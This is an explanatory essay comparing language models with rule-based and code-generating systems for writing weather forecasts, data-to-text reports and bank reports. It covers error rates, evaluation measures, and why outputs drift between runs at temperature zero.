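The ten-point gap is partly due to the models' different inputs. Weather services run a simulation many times with slight variations to see the range of possible outcomes. The vision model received only the middle of this range, while the language model received figures from near both ends, which the Met Office had chosen based on earlier experience. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and expect the vision model to overtake the language model eventually, because a text description loses some of the data.

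Neither average measures how often the forecasts were right. Steele and colleagues defend exact matching because they consider softer measures too lenient for a product that demands such precision. Exact matching is a reasonable test of format, since "rising" would be a mistake in a bulletin that only allows "increasing", but it is a weak test of content, because professionals also word the same forecast differently. Reiter and Belz give texts that three meteorologists wrote from the same wind data for 6 October 2000. One text includes "DECREASING 10 OR LESS BY LATE AFTERNOON" and another "EASING THROUGH LATE AFTERNOON / EARLY EVENING". Scored word by word against each other, these two texts have an F1 of 44%. This is a single example from a product with a looser format, and two Shipping Forecast writers would surely agree more often. But Steele and colleagues did not measure how often they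 do, so a reader cannot tell how far 62% falls short of a human score.

Reiter and Belz also checked whether overlap with human texts reflects accuracy. Fourteen experienced forecast readers saw the raw data and rated seven kinds of wind forecast on a seven-point scale. For accuracy, SumTime averaged 5.07, the simple flowchart 4.46 and the human forecasts 4.11. Of these differences, only SumTime's lead over the human forecasts was statistically significant. Despite its accuracy rating, the flowchart came last of the seven on BLEU, a common measure of shared words and phrases, with 0.106 against 0.227 for the human forecasts. Its texts were clumsy, and the readers rated them lower for clarity than the human ones. None of the five overlap measures tested correlated significantly with the accuracy ratings, although with seven systems only a strong correlation would have been significant.

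A better method is to compare the claims in two forecasts. In *WeatherSyn*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write four-day forecasts for 31 American cities. Besides measuring word overlap, they had a second language model sort the claims in each text into categories defined by experts, so that "temperatures rebound" and "increasing temperatures" would count as the same claim. Its labels matched human-corrected labels with an F1 of 94%. Comparing claims this way removes the penalty for harmless rewording, but numbers still need a separate check, because a category such as "wind increases" would fit both force 7 and force 9.

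The largest gap in the Shipping Forecast experiment is that nobody tested a rule-based system. Code had already done much of the work before the language model started, including the conversion into the bulletin's categories. For this part of the forecast, the model mostly had to decide which changes to mention and when they would happen, which SumTime's rules and the flowchart did for wind. The researchers also put the Met Office's detailed written guidance for forecasters into the prompts where they could, and a programmer could have based rules on the same guidance.

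Developers normally stop training a model when it begins to memorise its examples, because memorising tends to make it worse on new ones. For the Shipping Forecast, Steele and colleagues found that longer training improved scores for every element except air pressure. They explain that the model benefited from memorising exact word patterns. This suggests that the task is close to filling in a template, which already contains those patterns.

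### Do rule systems multiply?

Steele and colleagues accept that simple rules can produce a forecast when someone can code the conversion explicitly. They object that this approach scales poorly, because customers want forecasts for more and more purposes, in more formats and with personal details. If each product has its own rules, they argue, a weather service ends up with "an unnecessary proliferation of isolated microservices", small separate programs that someone has to maintain, whereas a general model could serve many products.

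FoG's history partly supports them. Its developers had expected the language of forecasts to stay the same, and were surprised when forecasters kept changing it. New topics appeared, such as warnings about ultraviolet radiation, and individual offices found wordings that suited their customers better. The developers ended up maintaining local variants of the system.

But the experiment itself supports the opposite view. Steele and colleagues first trained one vision model to write about sea state, visibility, weather and wind together, and its best F1 was 38%. Separate models for the four elements averaged 49% with the same training settings. They attributed the improvement to greater control, since each model could have its own training length, prompts and measures of success. They also split the language model's work into several tasks, including gale warnings, the general synopsis and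 the grouping of sea areas, each with its own instructions. So the number of components grew here too, and they are harder to test than rules.

Rule systems can share most of their code across languages and types of forecast. FoG used the same principles for ordering and combining clauses in English and French. SCRIBE, a later Canadian system, wrote forecasts for the general public before the weather service extended it to marine forecasts. Marcoux, Mclean and colleagues (2004), in *SCRIBE marine*, report that the public and marine forecasts used the same framework, with an additional set of rules for the sea. Adding a product then means writing a new set of rules, which takes far less work than building a new system.

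After installing SumTime at Weathernews, Sripada, Reiter and colleagues (2004) found that most of the maintenance work came from changes in input and output data formats. The Amazon language model also needs code to prepare its data, so a new data format would require the same work there.

Getting the rules right in the first place probably takes more work. The Aberdeen team studied old forecasts and questioned experts. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) write that the quality of the knowledge they obtained was the main problem with every method they tried, in this project and another. If forecasters disagree about what "late evening" means, a programmer has to discover the disagreement and choose a meaning. Training a model on the forecasters' texts avoids this step, but the model also picks up their inconsistent usage.

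Machines can now do part of the rule-writing, either through language models that write the code or through methods that learn rules directly from past reports. Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, used a program that searches for logical rules connecting weather data with the cloud and rain symbols on the forecast maps of an Italian region. The method can take into account the season and the weather in neighbouring places. Its rules are simple enough to translate into ordinary language, so an expert can read a rule and reject it before it affects a forecast. The method covers only map symbols, and extending it to write whole bulletins would take more work.

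The argument about scale is most convincing for requests that nobody can list in advance. A farmer might ask whether Thursday or Friday is better for spraying a particular field, and no weather service will write a template for that. The Shipping Forecast, by contrast, has a small vocabulary, a rulebook and the same 31 areas every day, so maintaining one set of rules for it is easy to justify.

### Forecasts that explain themselves

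In some weather reports, forecasters have to explain why the weather will change. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service write Area Forecast Discussions to explain the reasoning behind a local forecast. On 4 April 2026, the office in Des Moines, Iowa, wrote that winds would pick up as colder air moved in and made the temperature fall more steeply with height.

A template can easily report gusts of 30 to 40 mph, but to explain them it would need a rule for every mechanism that can produce strong winds, and more rules for days when several mechanisms interact or simulations give different results. FoG's developers avoided explanations for this reason. Language models can explain the gusts without these rules, but their explanations may be wrong.

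For *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,732 of these discussions, written at 13 offices between January and April 2026. They paired each one with data from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI system for weather prediction, and asked small language models to write the discussion from the data. They then trained one of these models, which has 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote four versions of a discussion, code scored each version, and training made the model more likely to write text like the higher-scoring versions. The researchers tested the trained model on 1,033 discussions from two offices, in Massachusetts and Tennessee, that they had left out of the training.

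| Measure | What it checks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical accuracy | Share of the two- and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's text that also appear in the model's | 14.05% | 13.73% |
| Style | Share of the forecaster's technical terms, from a list of 11, that the model also uses | 0.318 | 0.619 |
| Grounding | Average of three checks against the data: temperature, wind direction, and high or low pressure | 0.881 | 0.940 |

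The training nearly doubled the style score and improved grounding, but it did not improve numerical accuracy. The numerical score was low mostly because of the set-up. A forecaster's discussion covers up to a week, while the model received data for a single six-hour period, which was not enough to work out most of the numbers in the forecaster's text.

The measure also tests recall but not precision, a flaw that would matter more with complete data. If a forecaster uses ten numbers and the model reproduces all ten, the model scores 100%, even if it adds twenty invented ones. A report writer who wants to detect fabrications needs to measure the share of the model's numbers that the data supports.

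The grounding score is also lenient. The temperature check gives full marks if any number in the text is within 3°F of the forecast temperature, so a humidity of 70% would pass when the forecast is 68°F. The training also rewarded the model for nearly the same things that the style and grounding scores measure, such as technical vocabulary and the right wind direction. The gains show that the model learned to satisfy these checks even on data from unfamiliar offices, which is useful, but they are weak evidence of whether its explanations were sound. No forecaster assessed the explanations, which Singh and colleagues name as a limitation. They present their system as a tool for producing drafts that a meteorologist would review and edit.

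Larger models with better access to data have also done poorly at writing discussions. *Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) let models write and run programs to answer questions about the weather. They answered 76–91% of the easy questions correctly, most of which involved looking up or analysing data. The researchers scored written discussions from 0 to 1 by comparing their claims with those in an expert's text. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 0.27, and reached 0.43 on forecasts for the continental United States. More recent models may do better.

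In one version of that system, the output of the model's program was the final answer, which produced rigid texts that did poorly as discussions. In the other, the model could use the program's results when writing its answer, and the discussions improved. A similar hybrid system would suit a weather office. Code could first check the numbers in the model's draft, and the forecaster could then judge whether cold air really caused the wind.

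### Invented towns in Idaho

In January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The forecast map showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and no strong gusts just to the south at "Whata Bod", but neither place exists. Mellen reported in *'Whata Bod'*, a Washington Post story, that several other names on the map were also wrong.

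The agency confirmed that generative AI caused the errors. A spokeswoman, Erica Grow Cei, said a local office had used AI to create a base map, the background on which a forecast appears, and that it "inadvertently displayed illegible city names". In fact, the names were easy to read, which was most of the problem. Cei also said the office had corrected the map quickly. The post went up on a Saturday, and the office deleted it on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it.

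The agency does not commonly use AI for public material, but does not prohibit it. It had lost hundreds of employees over the previous year, and a tool that produces a map in seconds is attractive to a short-staffed office. The meteorologist Chris Gloninger doubted that the office would have used generative AI for a more dangerous event, but worried about public trust. In November, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, though the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

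Town names and positions rarely change, and weather offices already have them in digital maps. Code can place each name at its recorded coordinates from a stored map layer, which somebody has to check only when it changes. An image model redraws the labels each time, so somebody who knows the area would have to check every label on every map. The office could still have used a language model to write the cheerful line above the forecast, "Hold onto your hats!", because an odd choice of words there would not have misled anyone.

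## Data-to-text tests: writing the report or writing the code

The developers of FoG and SumTime had to study old forecasts and question forecasters before writing their rules. Language models can shorten this work in two ways. A model can write each report directly from the data, or it can write one program that produces all the reports. Researchers have tested both methods on public data, measuring how often they fail and how much work correcting the errors takes.

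### Direct writing: the QUINTD benchmark

Many benchmarks have been online for years, so a model may have seen the answers during its training. To avoid this, Kasner and Dušek (*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, 2024) built QUINTD, a tool that collects new data from public sources. Their benchmark has 100 test inputs for each of five tasks: writing a weather forecast from forecast data, a product description from phone specifications, a match summary from ice hockey results, a chart caption from health statistics over time, and a short description from facts in the open database Wikidata.

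A person or another language model compares each text with its data and marks every error, since the benchmark has no human-written reference texts to compare with. For example, if the data gives an actor's year of birth as 1981, writing 1991 is an incorrect fact, and calling the actor popular is a claim that nobody can check against the data. Both are fabrications. The person or model also marks misleading wording and poor style, but does not count omissions.

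In 2024, 76–86% of the texts from three open models with about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) had at least one factual or semantic error. Those models are now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent repeated the test with newer models in August 2026 (*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*). They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 (1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters). The table gives the share of texts with at least one error, followed by the average number of errors per text.

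| Data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 46% (0.74) | 22% (0.27) | 33% (0.45) | 11% (0.12) |
| Ice hockey | 73% (1.38) | 40% (0.59) | 47% (0.63) | 26% (0.37) |
| Health statistics | 87% (2.11) | 73% (1.20) | 61% (0.99) | 38% (0.53) |
| Phones | 71% (1.22) | 69% (1.17) | 34% (0.49) | 57% (1.05) |
| Weather | 99% (6.10) | 98% (3.37) | 92% (2.53) | 49% (0.76) |

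Averaged over the five kinds of data, 60% of the texts from Qwen3-8B had an error. That is better than the models of similar size did in 2024, although a different judge counted the errors. Larger models usually did better, but GPT-4.1 made more errors than Qwen3-32B when describing phones. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's errors there were claims that the specifications neither confirmed nor contradicted.

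Weather was the hardest for all three Qwen models, because a forecast has to summarise many records. Song and colleagues print one forecast, written by a specially trained small model, that gives 7.77°C and moderate rain for 3 January in Goulding, United States, and 7.46°C and overcast skies for the next day. Both temperatures are in the data, but the second is from 18:00 on 3 January. The records for 4 January show scattered clouds at midnight and a clear sky at 06:00 and noon. This forecast would pass a check that every number in the text appears in the data. A program that groups the records by date before writing would not make the mistake.

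Song and colleagues trained the Qwen models further on WebNLG, a collection of about 40,000 small sets of facts with texts that people wrote from them. This training reduced Qwen3-32B's weather errors from 2.53 to 1.86 per text but raised the smallest model's from 6.10 to 16.66. The smallest model's forecasts also became six times as long, which gave it more text in which to make errors.

The small model did better when it was trained on texts that a larger model had written from the same kinds of data. The best versions made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on everything except weather, where the best version made 2.01 errors per text. Training a small model this way is useful for organisations that must keep their data on their own computers.

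The paper's tables contain mistakes. The main table marks 1.86 as the best (lowest) weather score of any system, although GPT-4.1 scored 0.76. Another table lists GPT-4.1's average across all the data as 0.68 errors, but that figure leaves out Wikidata. With Wikidata included, the average of the five figures is 0.57. A short program could have calculated the average and marked the lowest score correctly.

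### How reliable are the judges?

The error counts come from GPT-5.1, which received the data, the text and instructions for marking errors. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the Qwen texts independently. The two judges agreed closely on which systems made more errors overall (a correlation of 0.96), but less closely on individual texts (0.67). Their counts for Qwen3-32B also differed. GPT-5.1 found 0.49 errors per phone description and Gemini found 0.10, while GPT-5.1 found 2.53 per weather text and Gemini found 3.69.

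Three of the researchers also marked errors by hand in 240 texts from four systems. For each kind of data, they compared their average error count for each system with GPT-5.1's. The correlations ranged from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for phones and weather. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only four systems a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The researchers also hardly agreed with one another on which statements were misleading.

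Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) found that language models judging another data-to-text competition usually ranked systems in the same order as people did, but gave them higher scores. The rankings in the QUINTD results are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. GPT-4.1's figures need particular caution because only another OpenAI model judged its output.

The error count also makes the models look better than they are because it excludes omissions. A forecast that left out a storm could still count as error-free. In a separate check, GPT-5.1 estimated that the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B covered only 46% of the important content in its weather forecasts.

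The models that Song and colleagues tested are all well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make far fewer errors. The large models that Kochelka and colleagues tested already added unsupported information to fewer than 1% of their texts, but each text had to express at most nine short facts. Most QUINTD tasks also require a model to choose and combine information.

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested that skill in September. They gave four open-weight models 100 invented tables with 15 rows each and asked for 20 statements per table, such as "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". People checked the statements for 30 tables per model. The share of true statements ranged from 56% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025.

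### From one statement to a whole report

An accuracy of 96.5% may sound high, but a report makes many statements and a single wrong one can mislead its reader. Suppose a report contains n statements, each wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent of each other. Each statement is right with probability 1 − p, so all of them are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one error is therefore:

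P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of p = 0.5% per statement and n = 40 statements per report, about 18% of reports would contain at least one error (1 − 0.995^40).

| Statements wrong | 10 per report | 40 per report | 200 per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 3.5% | 30% | 76% | 99.9% |

The last row uses GPT-OSS-120B's error rate. For a set of 20 statements, as in that test, the formula gives 51%. For 99% of 40-statement reports to be free of errors, a model could get at most about one statement in 4,000 wrong.

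Errors are often not independent. If a model misreads a unit or puts a record under the wrong day, several statements go wrong together, so the errors are concentrated in fewer reports. The QUINTD results show this for some models. If errors are independent and individually unlikely, an average of m errors per text means that a share of 1 − e^(−m) of the texts has at least one. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B averaged 5.21 errors per weather forecast, so about 99% of its forecasts should have contained an error, but only 72% did. For GPT-4.1, which averaged 0.76 errors per forecast, the formula gives 53%, close to the actual 49%.

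If a report has 40 statements that are each wrong 0.5% of the time, the share of reports with an error must be between 0.5% and 20%, whether or not the errors are independent. It is 0.5% when all the errors occur in the same reports and 20% when no report has more than one. The formula's 18% is close to the worst case, so it is a sensible figure for planning.

A faulty rule in a program produces the same error in every report that uses it. Suppose a model writes a program with 40 rules, one for each statement in a report, and has a 0.5% chance of getting each rule wrong. There is an 18% chance that the program contains a faulty rule and an 82% chance that every report it produces is right. If the model instead writes the reports directly, with the same error rate per statement, about 200 of the 1,095 reports that a station with three shifts produces in a year will contain an error.

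Without checking, the expected number of wrong statements over the year is the same for both methods. But the program is more practical to check, because its reviewer has to read 40 rules once, whereas a reviewer of the directly written reports has to read 43,800 statements a year.

### Having a model write the rules

Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had a model write such a program from WebNLG. Each fact in WebNLG consists of a subject, a predicate (the property or relation) and an object. The pump station's log could supply the facts (Pump 1, tripped at, 02:14) and (Pump 1, cause, high motor temperature). A rule for this pair of predicates might look like this:

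```
if predicates == ["tripped at", "cause"]:
    output = f"{pump} tripped at {time} because of {cause}."
```

The researchers showed Llama 3 70B one set of facts and the sentence a person had written from them. They asked for Python code that would produce this sentence and still work if the subjects and objects changed. They ran the code and accepted it if its output was almost identical to the human sentence, with a threshold of five single-character changes. If the code failed, the model received the error or the wrong output and had two chances to correct it. If neither correction worked, the model started again from scratch, and if it failed a second time, the researchers skipped the example.

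The process took just under seven hours and produced 3,408 rules. The model also generated examples for other combinations of predicates, which added about 110,000 rules but hardly changed the scores.

The researchers compared the finished program with the same Llama model writing each text directly, and with BART, a small, older language model that they had fine-tuned on WebNLG. They measured overlap with human texts using BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and five experts looked for errors in 75 texts from each system.

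| | Llama 3 writing directly | Fine-tuned BART | Code written by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 38.3 | 53.3 | 42.5 |
| Texts with unsupported facts | 7% | 33% | 13% |
| Texts with minor fabrications, such as misspelled names | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| Texts with omissions | 7% | 19% | 8% |
| Ungrammatical or hard to read | 19% | 16% | 13% |
| Time for the whole test set | 6,360 s (GPU) | 249 s (GPU) | 3 s (CPU) |

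BART had the best BLEU score but also by far the most fabrications, which is another reason not to judge reports by their overlap with human texts. The code ran very fast on an ordinary processor, while the other systems used a graphics processor (GPU).

The code produced unsupported facts in about twice as many texts as direct writing did. With 75 texts this difference could be chance, but code does not prevent fabrications if its rules contain them. One of the printed rules, which describes people by their birth, education and award, calls every person "he" and every award "prestigious", whatever the data contains. Another rule, which the model wrote from an example about a web company, would describe a brewery as offering "applications" in the brewing industry and producing "beer services".

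Such errors were easy to correct. The researchers picked five texts with fabrications and asked an experienced programmer to fix the code without AI tools. Each fix took three minutes on average. The fixes corrected all five texts and did not lower the automatic scores for the other texts.

### Inputs that the rules do not cover

If no rule matches all the facts in an input, the program applies the rule that covers the most of them, then repeats the process with the rest. If no rule covers a fact's predicate, the program writes a default sentence consisting of the subject, predicate and object. If the pump station got a vibration sensor, the report might read "Pump 1 vibration 11 mm/s" until somebody wrote a rule for vibration.

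This is a good way to fail because the sentence, though clumsy, keeps the fact, adds nothing to it and shows the reader that a rule is missing. But it can be ambiguous, as in "Smith supervisor Jones", which does not make clear who supervises whom.

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, developed a method that needs no human-written texts. It uses several copies of a model in different roles. One generates test inputs until every predicate has at least three tests, another designs the program, and a third writes its functions. The program then runs on the tests, and a model judges whether each output text is correct. If any are wrong, another copy chooses whether to rewrite individual functions or redesign the whole program. The process ends when the program passes every test or after 25 rounds (10 for GPT-4.1).

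The result was 16 programs, one for each subject area in WebNLG, averaging 168 lines each. Experts checked 100 texts from the programs that GPT-4.1 wrote and found no fabrications. They found unsupported facts in 5% of the texts that Llama 3.3 wrote directly and in 40% of BART's. Something was omitted in 6% of the programs' texts and 6% of Llama's.

Even with no fabrications found in 100 texts, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also gives code an advantage because GPT-4.1 wrote the programs while Llama 3.3 wrote the direct texts. When Lango and Dušek had Llama write programs too, code was no more accurate on ordinary data. A model judge found unsupported facts in 4.9% of the texts those programs produced, compared with 4.4% of the texts Llama wrote directly.

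Llama's programs were much more accurate than its direct writing on a test set containing false facts, created by swapping names. The judge found unsupported facts in 20.9% of the texts Llama wrote directly but in only 7.0% of those its programs produced. A running program uses no outside knowledge that could conflict with its input.

The programs' texts were less well written. On a set of true facts, the judge considered 73% of the texts from programs written by GPT-4.1 grammatical, compared with 98% of the texts Llama wrote directly. Some programs also crashed on the newer test sets because the dates had a different format. A crash is easier to notice than a wrong date, but it would still leave the crew without a report. A program for a pump station should therefore catch such errors and print the original log entry instead.

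WebNLG is also an easier task than most of QUINTD. A WebNLG program puts a few given facts into words, while a weather program also has to decide which changes to report. SumTime's developers wrote rules for that by hand, but neither Warczyński and colleagues nor Lango and Dušek tested whether a model could write such rules.

### Checking the program

Lango and Dušek tested how well people could understand the programs. They highlighted a random word in each of 25 texts and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that had produced it. An answer counted as correct if deleting that line removed the word. The engineers found the right line every time, in 9.6 seconds on average. They also corrected every omission the experts had found, nearly always in under five minutes.

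These advantages depend on reusing the same program. A model that writes a new program or database query for each report can make a new mistake each time, and that code runs without anyone having reviewed it. Eida and colleagues' models, for example, also wrote Python code to check each table's statements. The code's verdicts agreed with people's in 91% of cases, ranging from 80% for the smallest model to 97.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the code treated "most" as "all", and some rejected "X or Y" statements when only one condition was true. In at least eight cases, the code reported no rows contradicting a statement but still marked it false.

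A permanent program can contain the same mistakes, but its users can test it before relying on it. They should not leave all the tests to the model that wrote the code. If the model assumes that a reset pump is available, it may write that assumption into both a rule and the test for that rule, and the test will pass. Someone who knows the pumps has to read the rules, which is realistic for a program of 168 lines but not for a collection of 113,000 rules.

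## Bank reporting: whether the same input gives the same report

A bank may have to justify a report long after its readers have used it. Suppose a bank reports net credit losses of $412 million for the second quarter and says office loans caused most of the increase. Eight months later, a bank examiner asks where the figure and the explanation came from. If code calculated the figure, the bank can rerun the query on the saved data and get $412 million again. But if a language model wrote the explanation, the bank might give it the same prompt and data and get a different answer, such as that credit cards caused the increase. Both explanations may be partly true, but the bank will find it hard to defend either.

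*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measures how often five models produce the same output when a financial task is repeated. Khatchadourian and Franco, who work for IBM's financial services business, treat differences between runs as a regulatory problem as well as a technical one. They write that regulators "demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs".

### What regulators ask for

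Several of the documents Khatchadourian and Franco cite do not support such a strong claim. For example, they quote the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, as telling firms to "document all AI outcomes", but the letter they cite, CFTC (2024), contains no such instruction. In it, the regulator's staff remind firms of their existing duties and say they are creating no new binding rules. For instance, if the manager of a fund that trades derivatives uses generative AI to prepare account statements, the usual rules for such statements still apply in full. Khatchadourian and Franco also cite a letter from the OCC, which supervises US national banks, as a source of further oversight, but that letter, OCC (2025), is about crypto-assets.

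They quote the Financial Stability Board (FSB) as requiring "consistent and traceable decision-making". The FSB coordinates national financial authorities, and its publications are not binding. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (FSB, 2024) describes several problems with language models, including confident false statements and the difficulty of calculating error rates for free text. It adds that banks using AI must still follow the risk management rules that already apply to them. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026), a consultation paper from June, offers banks a "menu" of 12 practices and says it is not intended to set an international standard. The final version came out in October, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026).

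In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk that Khatchadourian and Franco had relied on. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable requirements. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, which excludes simple arithmetic and most programs that follow fixed rules. The guidance also excludes generative AI because it is new and changing fast. So if a bank adds up its losses with a query and has a language model explain them, the guidance covers neither step. A footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, leaves the controls for such tools to each bank's own risk management.

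Banks must file accurate returns and keep records whichever tool they use, so an examiner can ask how a bank arrived at a statement. The bank can answer much of that question without rerunning the model if it has stored the data, the prompt, the model's version, the output and a record of which words people later changed. It can then show what it reported and what data the report came from. Khatchadourian and Franco's system keeps such an archive, along with a hash of each output, which is a short code that software calculates from the text. Altering a single character of the text would change the hash.

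A rerun is more useful for testing an explanation. The examiner could remove the office loans from the data, run the model again and check whether the output still gives them as the cause. If the output varies even on the same data, one such test proves little, and the examiner would need many runs with the office loans and many without.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, a model always picks the token with the highest score, so random draws cannot cause drift. But the scores themselves can vary slightly from run to run. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. The effect is easy to see with three significant digits:

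| Calculation | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| (1,000 + 4) + 4 | 1,004, rounded to 1,000 | 1,004, rounded to 1,000 |
| 1,000 + (4 + 4) | 8 | 1,008, rounded to 1,010 |

The differences inside a model are common but usually tiny. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, describes a test that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the test produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

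A language model can give different reports for the same input because its workload changes from minute to minute. Its software adds numbers in a fixed order for any given workload, but that order can change when the workload does. Many engineers instead blame the graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines tested this explanation by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was the same to the last bit.

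A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. Each GPU core can compute a whole sum for one request when the batch is large. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and combines their subtotals, which saves time but changes the order of the additions. The bank's prompt might share a batch with 200 others in the afternoon and two others at night, so the model's scores would differ slightly.

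Rounding differences usually don't change the report, because the best token leads by a wide margin. But suppose the model has written "The rise came mainly from", and in the afternoon "office" scores 14.2032 and "card" scores 14.2031. A rounding difference at night could put "card" ahead. Each later token depends on the text before it, so one changed word can lead to a whole paragraph about consumers instead of commercial property.

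Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The 992 texts must have split again later into at least 72 versions.

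Some drift is more harmful. Khatchadourian and Franco cite research by Baldwin and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at temperature zero.

### Fixing the order of the additions

To stop the drift, Thinking Machines wrote new kernels, the small GPU programs that do a model's calculations. These kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, one step combines information from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split them into four groups of 250 or two groups of 500, depending on how many groups are needed to keep the GPU's cores busy. The batch-invariant kernel always makes three groups of 256 and one of 232.

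With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a speed test on one GPU, a model with 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the ordinary software, though Thinking Machines had put little effort into making the kernels fast.

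A bank that writes a few hundred reports a quarter would hardly notice the extra seconds, but a provider with millions of customers might need about 60% more GPUs to keep the same pace. The provider therefore has a good reason not to make this the default.

Thinking Machines published the kernels with an example for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, so a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use this method. A bank that rents a model over the internet cannot replace the provider's kernels. With some leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, it also cannot set the temperature to zero.

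Even batch-invariant kernels may give different results on another type of GPU or with another software version. A bank that wants to repeat a run after eight months therefore needs the same model, prompt, software versions and type of hardware.

### The IBM study

Khatchadourian and Franco gave their five models three tasks:

- **Questions about annual reports.** Software searched the 2024 reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase for relevant passages, and the model answered from them with a citation. One question asked for JPMorgan's net credit losses in 2023.
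- **Client updates.** The model wrote a short summary in JSON, including a legal disclaimer that had to match a fixed text word for word.
- **Database queries.** The model turned a request in English into a query for an invented database with about 1,000 entries.

The researchers ran each task 16 times per model at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. They also removed a source of drift unrelated to the model. A search program can return two equally relevant passages in either order, which changes the model's prompt. The researchers' software broke such ties by fixed rules, starting with which section of the annual report a passage came from.

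The table shows the consistency scores as runs out of 16.

| Model | Questions, T = 0 | Questions, T = 0.2 | Updates, T = 0 | Updates, T = 0.2 | Queries, T = 0 | Queries, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Granite-3-8B | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
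| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The two small models gave the same output every time at temperature zero, while GPT-OSS-120B scored only two out of 16 for consistency. At temperature 0.2, the four models other than GPT-OSS-120B still never varied their database queries, but all four varied their answers to questions.

Queries probably drift less because they are short and leave little choice of words. One request, "Compute total amount across all transactions", has one obvious query of perhaps a dozen tokens. Even the large model in the Feynman test produced its first 102 tokens identically in all 1,000 runs. An answer about a bank's main risk factors is longer and can use many equally good wordings, so the model more often chooses between tokens with nearly equal scores.

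The drift at 0.2 is a little surprising because the researchers also fixed the seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. With the same seed, a server should repeat the same draws. Either the seed did not take effect in every run, or small differences in the scores changed the outcome of a draw.

### Does a larger model drift more?

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that consistency falls as models get larger. They recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks and label GPT-OSS-120B "non-compliant".

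Comparing these five models cannot establish that size causes drift, because they came from five developers and also differ in design and training. Khatchadourian and Franco call drift in the largest models "an emergent property of model architecture", but the model that gave 1,000 identical texts for Thinking Machines is almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B. That result also shows that serving software can cause drift, and a bank can change that software.

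GPT-OSS-120B scored two out of 16 on both the short query and the long answer. With Llama and Mistral, the short query varied much less than the long answer, as expected if differences build up as a text gets longer. GPT-OSS-120B may not follow this pattern because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so even a short query comes after a longer text in which small differences can grow. Another possible reason is the way IBM's cloud service ran the model. The study did not test either explanation.

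Sixteen runs is also a small sample. At 95% confidence, a score of two out of 16 is compatible with a true rate from 3.5% to 36%, which is still clearly worse than the small models. But a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%, so the small models' 100% score does not guarantee that they always give the same report. A test of this size can easily miss rare differences. Only eight of the 1,000 texts about Feynman had "New York City" where they first diverged, and a random sample of 16 texts would have missed all eight about 88% of the time.

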